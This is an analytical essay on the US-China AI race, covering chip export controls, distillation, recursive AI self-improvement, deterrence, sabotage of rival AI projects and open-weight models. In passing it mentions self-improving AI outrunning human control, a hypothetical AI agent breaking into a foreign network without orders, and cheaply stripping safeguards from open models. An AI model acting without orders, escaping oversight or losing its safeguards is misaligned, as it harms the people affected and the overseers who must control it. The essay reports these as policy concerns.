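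K3's weaknesses in cyberattacks offer some evidence. British and American government testers asked models to write attacks for 41 known software flaws (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. The public versions of the American models have safeguards that block much of this work, so a company training its own model on their outputs would collect few examples of it.

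This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because K3 was also weak at research-level mathematics, and American models do not refuse mathematics questions. Moonshot may have put little effort into K3's hacking ability, or K3 may have had too little training for the hardest problems of any kind.

No one has published a good measurement of how many months distillation saves. DeepSeek's measured lag is four to nine months shorter than expected, but distillation explains only part of that difference, along with published methods, skilled engineers and uncounted chips. Distillation probably saves a few months. That would be large compared with a lag of four to six months, but much less than the House committee suggests.

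### Signs of a shortage

Anthropic says that executives at leading Chinese AI companies call a lack of compute one of their main limits and blame the export controls. Anthropic wants tighter controls and is reporting these statements second-hand, but the executives have little reason to admit such a weakness to investors and customers unless it is real. Paul Triolo, a consultant who is often skeptical of the controls, made a similar point about Chinese-made chips, saying "Their problem is they can't get the volume," according to Egypt Independent.

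Prices follow the same pattern. In April 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. But by December, according to Huxiu, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 15 points higher for $1.01. Mowshowitz noted that K3's best scores also took many more tokens than American models typically use on similar tests. A company can make up for a weaker model by letting it think for longer, but each answer then uses more computing power. That is a serious problem if the company doesn't have enough chips to serve its users.

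The clearest case of a chip-related delay is DeepSeek's R2, which the company couldn't finish training on Huawei's chips. For other late models, it is hard to tell whether chips caused the delay.

Brookings attributes the chip shortage at Chinese startups to limited capital as well as export controls. Even Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese companies in AI, plans to invest only about $53 billion over three years, while Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend an average of about $180 billion each in 2026 alone. Without any controls, Chinese companies would have more and better chips than they do now, but still far fewer than their American competitors, so the controls don't account for the whole lag.

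Within China, the companies with the most chips don't always have the best models. MiniMax and Moonshot ranked above Alibaba in December, although Alibaba is much larger. Skill matters a lot among companies that have enough chips to compete.

### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek inventive

Graylin describes DeepSeek's efficiency gains as "innovations born of constraint", which would mean the controls helped create the competitor they were supposed to hold back. But Amodei wrote in January 2025 that the controls were not the main reason DeepSeek innovated and that its engineers were simply very talented.

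Scarcity probably affected what DeepSeek's engineers worked on, since they put great effort into hiding the delays caused by the H800's slow links. But a design like mixture of experts saves money for any company, and American companies with plenty of chips were looking for similar savings. Amodei's denial is reasonable for most of what made V3 cheap but too strong for the techniques that dealt with slow links.

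His denial also weakens his own evidence. If DeepSeek had nearly as many resources as American companies, as he argued, its success in 2024 doesn't show how well a company can do when it is short of chips.

There has been little evidence since then that scarcity is an advantage overall. Moonshot got closest to the American frontier by building a very large model, and the Chinese cost advantage had mostly disappeared by December. A company short of chips has a strong reason to look for better methods, but it can run fewer experiments to find them.

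### What would confirm or refute the premise

The calculation above implies that each doubling of the compute gap should add two to three months to the lag. The United States had about six times as much compute as China at the end of 2025 and probably has ten times as much or more now. If chips matter as much as Amodei thinks, Chinese models released in 2027 should be two or three months further behind on CAISI's private tests than those released in mid-2026. A lag of six months or less through the end of 2027, with the compute gap still above tenfold, would be strong evidence against the premise, especially if American companies had stopped most distillation by then.

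The US rule on remote access, whose grace period ends in February 2027, allows a more specific test of whether chips or distillation matters more. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in data centers abroad, so the rule should hurt them more than companies that train inside China. A crackdown on distillation would hurt every company that copies American models, however many chips it has. If Alibaba and ByteDance fall behind their Chinese rivals during 2027, a shortage of chips is the likely cause. If all the Chinese companies fall behind together, distillation probably mattered more.

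## Whether a lead in AI becomes a lasting lead in power

A six-month lead over China in AI makes the US more powerful only if the lead lasts or grows, and the US turns its better AI into economic and military strength before China catches up. Amodei also fears that China could match American AI and make better military use of it.

### What polarity means

Political scientists use polarity to mean the number of great powers in the world. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz ranked states by their combined strength in population and territory, natural resources, the economy, the armed forces, and the stability and competence of the government. Excelling in only one of these does not make a state a great power under his ranking. By the same measure, the Cold War world was bipolar because the US and the Soviet Union were far ahead of everyone else. Waltz thought they would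 have been the two strongest military powers even without nuclear weapons.

Kenneth Waltz thought a world with two great powers was less likely to have a major war than one with several. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), he reasoned that each power knows who its main rival is, watches it constantly and responds quickly to its gains. Neither depends much on allies, so an ally that changes sides can't upset the balance.

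William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that a world with one great power would be peaceful and lasting. After the Soviet collapse, the US was so far ahead in economic, military and technological strength that he thought no group of other states could balance it. He expected peace because no rival could hope to win a contest for leadership, and he expected US dominance to last partly because any country in Europe or Asia that tried to challenge it would alarm its own neighbors first. Waltz disagreed, arguing in 2000 that unipolarity was the least durable arrangement because dominant states take on too much and others fear them even when they behave well.

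Amodei counts only the countries that have powerful AI, so a world can be unipolar in his sense but bipolar in Waltz's. Similarly, from 1945 to 1949 only the US had nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union was already the other great power. Graylin cites how briefly that monopoly lasted as a reason to doubt that any lead in AI would be permanent.

Amodei would answer that powerful AI adds to every other source of power. He told ChinaTalk that it would be like gaining a country of 10 million people, each as capable as a Nobel Prize winner in any field. They would speed up science and the economy, analyze intelligence and control swarms of drones. If that is right, a country with a monopoly on powerful AI could become a unipolar power in Wohlforth's sense too, but only if it kept the monopoly long enough to use it.

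Waltz's theory also suggests that two AI powers might be less dangerous than Amodei fears, but it assumes that each side can see what the other has and match it in time. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but training runs are "far easier to conceal", according to a June 2026 Anthropic report quoted in Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. If AI also improves very fast, a response that takes two years may come too late. Two AI powers could therefore be less stable than the two nuclear powers were.

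Amodei has since described a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He was discussing how developers should behave, so he may have meant mostly American companies. But if many of these actors were foreign, the world would be neither unipolar nor bipolar.

### How a lead could grow

In January 2025, Amodei briefly argued that a temporary lead might last because AI can help make smarter AI. The leading company's model would first take over part of the company's research, such as writing code and running experiments. The next model would then arrive sooner and be better at research, so it would speed up the one after that. A company with a weaker model would get less help and improve more slowly.

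Chips matter at each stage because both the AI systems doing the research and their experiments run on them. Anthropic argues that a "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and eventually into a durable lead.

A simple example shows how the lead can grow even if the follower loses no time. Let one unit be the progress that the leading company used to make in a year. The follower starts 12 months behind, at −1. The leader's AI then makes its research five times faster. One possible follower gets the same speedup when it reaches the same level a year later, and another never gets it:

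| Years after the leader speeds up | Leader | Follower that speeds up a year later | Follower that never speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 2 |

The follower that speeds up stays 12 months behind, but the gap in ability grows from one unit to five within a year. In a conflict, this gap matters more than the lag in months, because each side faces what the other has now. The follower that never speeds up is 13 units behind after three years, and its lag has grown to about 31 months.

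The gap can shrink in the same way. If the leader's research returned to its old speed, a follower 12 months behind would close all but one unit of the gap within a year.

### What could stop it

New ideas may get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of the total research ever done makes AI *r* times as many doublings more efficient. For example, if *r* is 2, doubling the total research doubles efficiency twice. Whenever efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, but the next doubling also requires more research than the last. Each doubling then takes

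2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, and a follower repeats the leader's path exactly a year later, the results are:

| *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Leader's efficiency relative to the follower's after the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 1.07 times |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 2 times |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 4.7 times |

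When *r* is above 1, progress speeds up without any new chips, and a one-year lead becomes more and more valuable. When *r* is below 1, progress slows and the lead shrinks to almost nothing.

Nobody knows the true value well. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses one reason why estimates may be too high. Some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his made-up example, mixture of experts gives a gain of 1.1x in a small run and 4x in a run with 100,000 times as much compute. If past gains like this depended on growing supplies of chips, AI researchers with a fixed supply would find fewer of them. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. He is guessing about how they measure it, though,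 and wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

A shortage of chips could also slow the leader, since even very good AI researchers have to wait for their experiments to finish. According to Goldstein, Anthropic expects that once AI can do the research, the pace of progress will depend entirely on available compute. This would limit a runaway lead, but it would also make America's larger stock of chips more valuable than it is now, which strengthens the case for the controls.

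Theft is the fastest way for a follower to close the gap. In the example with five times faster research, China could make up all five units in a day by stealing the leader's model, and it would also gain the AI researchers. Graylin thinks keeping software secret is almost impossible. He cites reports that unauthorized people accessed Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company's accidental leak of the source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. But a tool's source code is much less valuable than a model's parameters, and China would still need chips to run a stolen model.

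Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is a slower way to catch up. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could be around 18 months if Chinese companies did not distill American models. That implies distillation saves them 9 to 12 months, which is more than other evidence suggests, and Anthropic wants the government to act against distillation. But distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so if a company kept its best model for AI research to itself, rivals could not distill it.

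American companies may also decide to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that self-improving AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also wants to avoid self-improvement without human oversight. In 2025, Amodei thought a temporary American lead might last because of self-improvement. If American companies restrain self-improvement for safety, they give up much of the growth in their lead.

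### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the best public data on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of

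−ln *p*

where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. As in the example above, faster progress would widen the gap for a follower repeating OpenAI's path six months later, from 0.011 at the old pace to 0.078 at the new one. Before 2026, OpenAI took three and a half years to reduce the loss by 0.078.

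But the loss is a poor measure of overall ability because it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though its models got much better. A sevenfold speedup in the loss therefore doesn't mean ability is growing seven times faster. OpenAI also used only a small amount of test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

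It is even harder to tell how much of the speedup AI caused. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Anthropic's June report offered some internal evidence. According to Goldstein, the company's typical engineer was producing eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80% of its code. But that doesn't mean research sped up eightfold, since it also requires ideas and chips for experiments.

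METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, got unusually close access to investigate the question. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Two pseudonymous writers on the forum LessWrong explain the acceleration without self-improvement. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use chips it had not yet put into larger training runs. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist finds that scores on Epoch AI's index of ability began to rise about twice as fast for OpenAI's models in 2024, when the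 company introduced reasoning models, and for Anthropic's in late 2025. If AI were driving the speedup, one would expect it to keep compounding, but each company seems to have sped up only once. Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

These explanations account for much of the data, so the speedup is weak evidence that American companies have begun to pull away through self-improvement. The next year should help show whether a backlog or self-improvement caused it. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly once it has used up the old ideas and spare chips. If AI is doing more of the research, the fast decline should continue or get steeper. Pachocki expects AI to help bring a burst of advances in pretraining, possibly as early as 2027.

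### Whether equal AI would favor China

Amodei worries about a bipolar world partly because he thinks China's military focus and large industrial base would let it get more military power out of the same AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would let China dominate democracies militarily, "for example with AI-driven drones".

Jeffrey Ding's research is the strongest evidence against the claim about focus. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain power from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, more by adopting them across the economy than by inventing them first. In the late 19th century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the US spread machine-based manufacturing through far more of its industry and became the leading economy.

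Ding thinks China is weak at this kind of diffusion. He writes in ChinAI that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, despite having strong suppliers such as Alibaba. He also thinks the US military probably leads the world in using private companies to adopt cloud computing. In a forthcoming paper, he compares how well the two countries share technologies, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military, and finds that China lags significantly.

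This is good evidence against the common assumption that Beijing can order its companies and army to work together. It is weaker evidence about a few military projects that Chinese leaders consider urgent. A country whose small businesses are slow to adopt cloud computing can still put AI into drones quickly. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. These purchases show that the military wants to use AI, but not that the systems work well in combat.

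Anthropic also argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it. Ding concedes this may be partly true, because Chinese rules require some companies to report software vulnerabilities to the government. But the rules are vague about who must report and how serious a flaw must be before it has to be reported, and Chinese researchers still disclose vulnerabilities to others.

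Ding's evidence does not address Amodei's point about industry. China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations, according to Graylin, and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. If both sides had the same software for controlling drones, the side that could build more drones would have a large advantage.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, objects in *The Race to What?* (2026) that Amodei treats a lead in AI as if it were national power. He points out that, besides AI, drones require minerals, factories, engineers, supply chains and trained military units. The objection weakens Amodei's hope that better models alone could give the US a lasting lead. But it supports his fear about a world in which the two countries have equally good AI, because China is strong in most of the things Bauschard lists.

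### How fast armies can use new models

In its *2028* paper, Anthropic claims that a government can field a new AI ability "in weeks, not years". The paper's examples are targeting, finding software vulnerabilities and coordinating drone swarms. As evidence, it cites a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks.

Ding replies that people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones and that history suggests much longer delays. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and its main effects were in communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons. More than ten other general-purpose technologies he studied also spread slowly.

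The disagreement is partly about which military uses of AI people have in mind. A military that already has thousands of drones and a fast way to update them could install better software within weeks. Reorganizing supply, training and command around AI would take far longer, because people have to learn new jobs and commanders have to trust the results.

Cyber operations are the best example of quick adoption. Anthropic released Mythos to selected partners in April 2026. By the summer, National Security Agency officials were arguing that without it, it would be much harder to detect and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems, according to the newspaper report *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The government was also testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. Adoption took months, which was much faster than in Ding's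 historical cases.

Politics and certification requirements slow other military uses of AI. In July the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by September 1, but within a month it told them they could ignore the order for the time being. Graylin writes that the US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work. He mentions reports that planners of the American operations against Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old.

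That delay is longer than the American lead. If a new Chinese model was nine months behind the American frontier but Chinese forces could use it immediately, they would have a model 11 months ahead of the one American forces were using. Graylin believes that Chinese agencies face far fewer testing delays, but he offers little evidence, and Ding's research gives some reason to doubt it. The US could still gain more from shortening its own certification process by a year than from adding a few months to China's lag.

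A reader commenting on Ding's newsletter objects that Ding doesn't take seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself massively in a short time. Ding addresses this only briefly. He notes that the engineers on OpenAI's project with AI-written code still had to reorganize their work around it, and he expects the same adjustment to take much longer across a whole army.

Self-improvement mainly speeds up invention, so it wouldn't by itself disprove Ding's view of diffusion. A sufficiently capable AI might also speed up adoption by doing much of the work that people had to do with earlier technologies, such as rewriting old software, training staff and redesigning procedures. Building factories, testing weapons and getting political approval would still take time. Ding's history is therefore a good guide to most military uses, but a poor one to cyberattacks and other work done entirely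 in software.

His view also undermines Amodei's hope for the American lead, along with the fear of Chinese parity. If armies need decades to make good use of AI, an American lead of one or two years would end long before it could change the balance of power. Both the hope and the fear become more plausible if armies need only weeks.

### Nuclear deterrence

China's nuclear weapons limit what the US could do with even a large lead. Graylin argues that a lead would be decisive only if the US used it in an all-out first strike, and that China's retaliation would be devastating.

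To escape this, the US would have to destroy almost all of China's weapons or shoot down those that remained. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads. If a first strike destroys a share *a* of them and missile defenses stop a share *d* of the rest, the number that reach their targets is

600 × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*)

With both shares at 90%, six warheads get through, enough to destroy several cities. Even if the first strike destroyed 99%, the expected number getting through would still be 0.6.

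In "The Free World Must Prevail," part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that AI could overcome this obstacle. Rapid progress could produce nearly perfect missile defenses, he argues, and robot factories could build millions of interceptors and billions of drones. He acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical difficulties would slow this down. Inventing a better interceptor might take AI days, but building and testing enough of them would take much longer, and China could make more warheads in the meantime.

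Nuclear deterrence is therefore likely to prevent a lead of one or two years from becoming military domination. It offers much less protection against cyberattacks, economic pressure or a rapid gain in conventional weapons, because a threat to start a nuclear war over any of these is hard to believe. The US could therefore gain a great deal of influence without challenging China's nuclear deterrent.

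### Sabotage

A country that expects to fall hopelessly behind could also attack its rival's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state racing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the result. It could use a superintelligence it controls to dominate them, and losing control would endanger everyone. On this view, the rivals have good reason to stop the project. They could begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, hack its data centers or power supply, and finally bomb them.

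Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation already exists and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make the situation more stable, they recommend that governments make clear which projects would provoke an attack, build large data centers away from cities, and consider letting rivals inspect them.

If they are right, a small American lead is safer than a large one. China might tolerate being a year behind, but it would have the most reason to attack just as the American lead began to compound. Bauschard cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. He writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window".

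But threats of sabotage are much less reliable than nuclear deterrence. China would have to know when an American project was becoming dangerous, and AI progress has no obvious threshold that would justify an attack. Even a successful attack on a data center might only delay the project, since the company has other data centers and can keep copies of its model elsewhere. Bombing targets in the US would risk nuclear war. Cyberattacks carry less risk, but they could become harder as the US uses its better AI to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems. That prospect would give China a reason to act early.

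Taiwan is more exposed, because TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips there. A war over the island could stop the supply of new chips to American companies for years. The companies would keep the chips they already have, which give the US several times China's computing power, but the gap would stop growing. China could therefore damage the American advantage in chips that the controls rely on. Doing so would greatly harm China too, but it would be more willing to accept that harm if it believed it was about to fall behind permanently.

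Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they call super intelligence, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could help if, for example, an AI agent broke into a foreign network without orders and the other government mistook the intrusion for an ordered attack. It would do less to calm a government that correctly understood its rival's progress and feared it.

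## Open-weight models and the spread of methods

Amodei's two worlds differ in which countries have powerful AI. But DeepSeek let anyone download V3 and R1, and it published detailed reports on how it built them. If someone does the same with powerful AI, no country can keep that AI to itself, however many chips the country has.

### The case against counting countries

Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face raised this objection in January 2025. He accepted that talk of an arms race might make sense if both DeepSeek and Anthropic kept their models closed, but wrote that open source "knows no border". A company anywhere could run DeepSeek's model without sending data to China, and developers around the world had already made several hundred adapted versions. Hugging Face was working to reproduce the part of R1's training that DeepSeek had not published.

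Wolf's other argument was about resilience. If the whole world relied on one company's AI, a failure in that company's data centers would stop work everywhere. Many independent providers can run an open-weight model, and people can run small ones on their own devices. Wolf was thinking of technical failures, but governments can cut off access too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). The restrictions were later lifted, but Washington could not have imposed them on a model that foreigners had already downloaded.

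A community article on Hugging Face, *Why we (don't) need export control* (2025), calls Amodei's choice between a unipolar and a bipolar world a debating technique that hides a third possibility, a world with many AI powers. In that world, scientists everywhere could inspect open models and correct their errors and biases. The article also warns of a precedent, since the US could use the same reasoning to restrict chips for Europe if a European company threatened its lead. But it accepts as "undeniable" that well-enforced controls can determine whether the world is unipolar. It objects mainly to Amodei's preference for a unipolar world, and much less to his claim about what the controls can do.

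A Chinese AI engineer went further in a rebuttal that circulated widely on WeChat and appeared in English in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. The engineer thought any team with enough money and engineering skill could have matched DeepSeek, because researchers share so many of their papers, code and working practices. The engineer predicted that export controls would delay some Chinese breakthroughs, but that AI would eventually spread like energy or cloud computing, with the US, China, Europe, Japan and India all taking part.

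These arguments are strongest together. Suppose a Chinese company builds powerful AI and publishes the model's weights. The number of countries with powerful AI then jumps from one to nearly all of them, so the world is never bipolar. The US gets the model too, so China gains no advantage from having built it. If Chinese developers are only months behind and publish their models, a unipolar world would last only months.

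Something like this has already happened with hacking. In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners in April. The Commerce Department's standards institute called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far, but that doesn't confirm that it equals Mythos. If the developer's report is right, the American monopoly on this ability lasted about five months, after which anyone could download a model that had it. The committee adds that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to remove such a model's safeguards.

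### What a download does not supply

A downloaded model still needs chips to run on. Stored as 4-bit numbers, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single working copy needs at least 18 of them, which cost $450,000 at $25,000 each. A copy can serve many users at once, and a company can rent the chips, but this is far from the local use that Wolf had in mind. Local use is realistic for much less capable models like Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which takes up less than 14 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on a good laptop.

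Even if every country has the same model, the number of chips limits how much AI each can run. A country with 18,000 H100s could run 1,000 copies of K3. By the end of 2025 the US had about 14 million H100-equivalents, enough to run nearly 800,000 copies. This comparison is rough, because H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, not memory. If powerful AI is valuable mainly because a country can run millions of copies of it, as in Amodei's "country of geniuses", the US keeps most of its advantage even when other countries can download the same models. Downloads help a hacker or a terrorist much more, since either may need only one copy.

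A developer who downloads a model's weights can adapt them cheaply, but still needs many chips to train a better model from scratch. Published methods help American companies too, and methods now also flow out of China. *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, published by Hugging Face, reports that the most popular research papers on its site come largely from Chinese organizations such as ByteDance and DeepSeek. Even so, almost two years after the engineer's rebuttal, American models still lead, and shared methods have not produced a new AI power in Europe, Japan or India that rivals the United States and China.

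The objection is right about access to existing models but mostly wrong about the ability to build new ones and run them at scale. It also depends on someone continuing to publish models and methods.

### Whether the releases will continue

Publishing weights wins users and prestige but does not pay for training. In spring 2026, Alibaba kept Qwen3.6-Plus closed and Zhipu did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this to the companies' need to make money. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes how Alibaba then kept its stronger Qwen3.7-Max closed too, while giving away smaller models. In May, Anthropic concluded that Chinese companies seemed to be moving away from open source.

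That view was too simple, because Moonshot released K3 two months later. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster points out that observers have predicted a crackdown since R1, "yet the open releases have kept coming". In July, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability", and Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance them.

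Beijing has since taken some steps toward control. Over the summer, its officials talked with Chinese companies about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to three people familiar with the talks cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. PBS News reported that these could restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more, which would include a model the size of K3. However, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the draft exempts technology already in the public domain and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect Beijing to allow basic models to be released freely, review frontier models,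 and keep the most sensitive ones in China.

DeepSeek adopted a similar system on December 3, 2026. It still favors open weights, but it now compares each new model with existing ones on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The tiers below come from Liu (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | When DeepSeek will publish the weights |
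|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | After it passes the safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | After further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an internal committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Only with committee approval and a clear safety margin |

It is too early to know how strictly DeepSeek will apply these rules, but both they and Beijing's draft controls are tightest for frontier models. The first Chinese model to meet Amodei's definition of powerful AI would face both. The objection assumes that a Chinese company would publish such a model, which is the kind it is least likely to publish. Users could keep the older models they had downloaded, but these would fall further behind every month.

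### Chinese models in American companies

Open weights pose a more immediate threat to the American lead in use and sales. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company favored Alibaba's Qwen over ChatGPT for its customer service chatbot because Qwen was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). By spring 2026 Chinese models made up 41% of global downloads of open models, ahead of American ones for the first time, according to a Hugging Face figure cited in Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. However, downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it.

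The Republican chairs of two House committees obtained better evidence for their report of November 20, 2026. They asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for documents and briefings. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the numbers. Qwen models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

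The chairs compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairs fear that Chinese developers will raise prices once companies depend on them, and note that new licenses already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Their 12 recommendations include building American open-weight models and barring Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

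The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. Beijing cannot switch off a model that Airbnb runs on American servers, although it could block the release of newer versions, so the chairs' fear of a sudden cutoff is less reasonable than their concern about hidden flaws. That concern is reasonable because it is harder to find every copy of a model, some of which may have been renamed, than to find a Huawei radio on a cell tower.

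China has earned little from this adoption so far. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a cycle in which wide use leads to better models, which are then used more widely, and counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba can learn from the adapted versions that developers publish, but it cannot easily learn from Airbnb's conversations, because they stay on Airbnb's own servers.

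American developers have lost some sales, but not enough to stop their growth. In August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune. American companies need customers' money to buy chips, so if free models took a much larger share of the market, that could weaken Amodei's premise that these companies will keep spending more on training.

Export controls do little about this. Anthropic argues that a shortage of chips limits how many customers Chinese companies can serve, which is true of models they run themselves, but with an open-weight model, the customer supplies the chips. Airbnb runs Qwen in the US, where the controls do not apply, so Alibaba can gain users there without using any of its scarce chips.

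### The open letter of July 2026

K3's release led the Trump administration to consider acting against Chinese open-weight models, and reports spread that it might ban American companies from using them. On July 24, 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared an open letter against "premature restrictions". The letter initially had about 25 signers, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and IBM, according to Fortune (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and by August 3 the letter had more than 270 signers.

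Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models let businesses and universities build on advanced AI without training their own, keep markets competitive, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. The signers admit that nobody can recall weights after release, but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model. They want the government to treat distillation as a normal technique and to act only against unlawful copying. The letter mentions neither China nor export controls, so companies that disagree about selling chips to China could all sign it.

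Many of the signatories had a commercial reason to sign. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs open-weight models, and DoorDash uses Chinese models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. Axios reported that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

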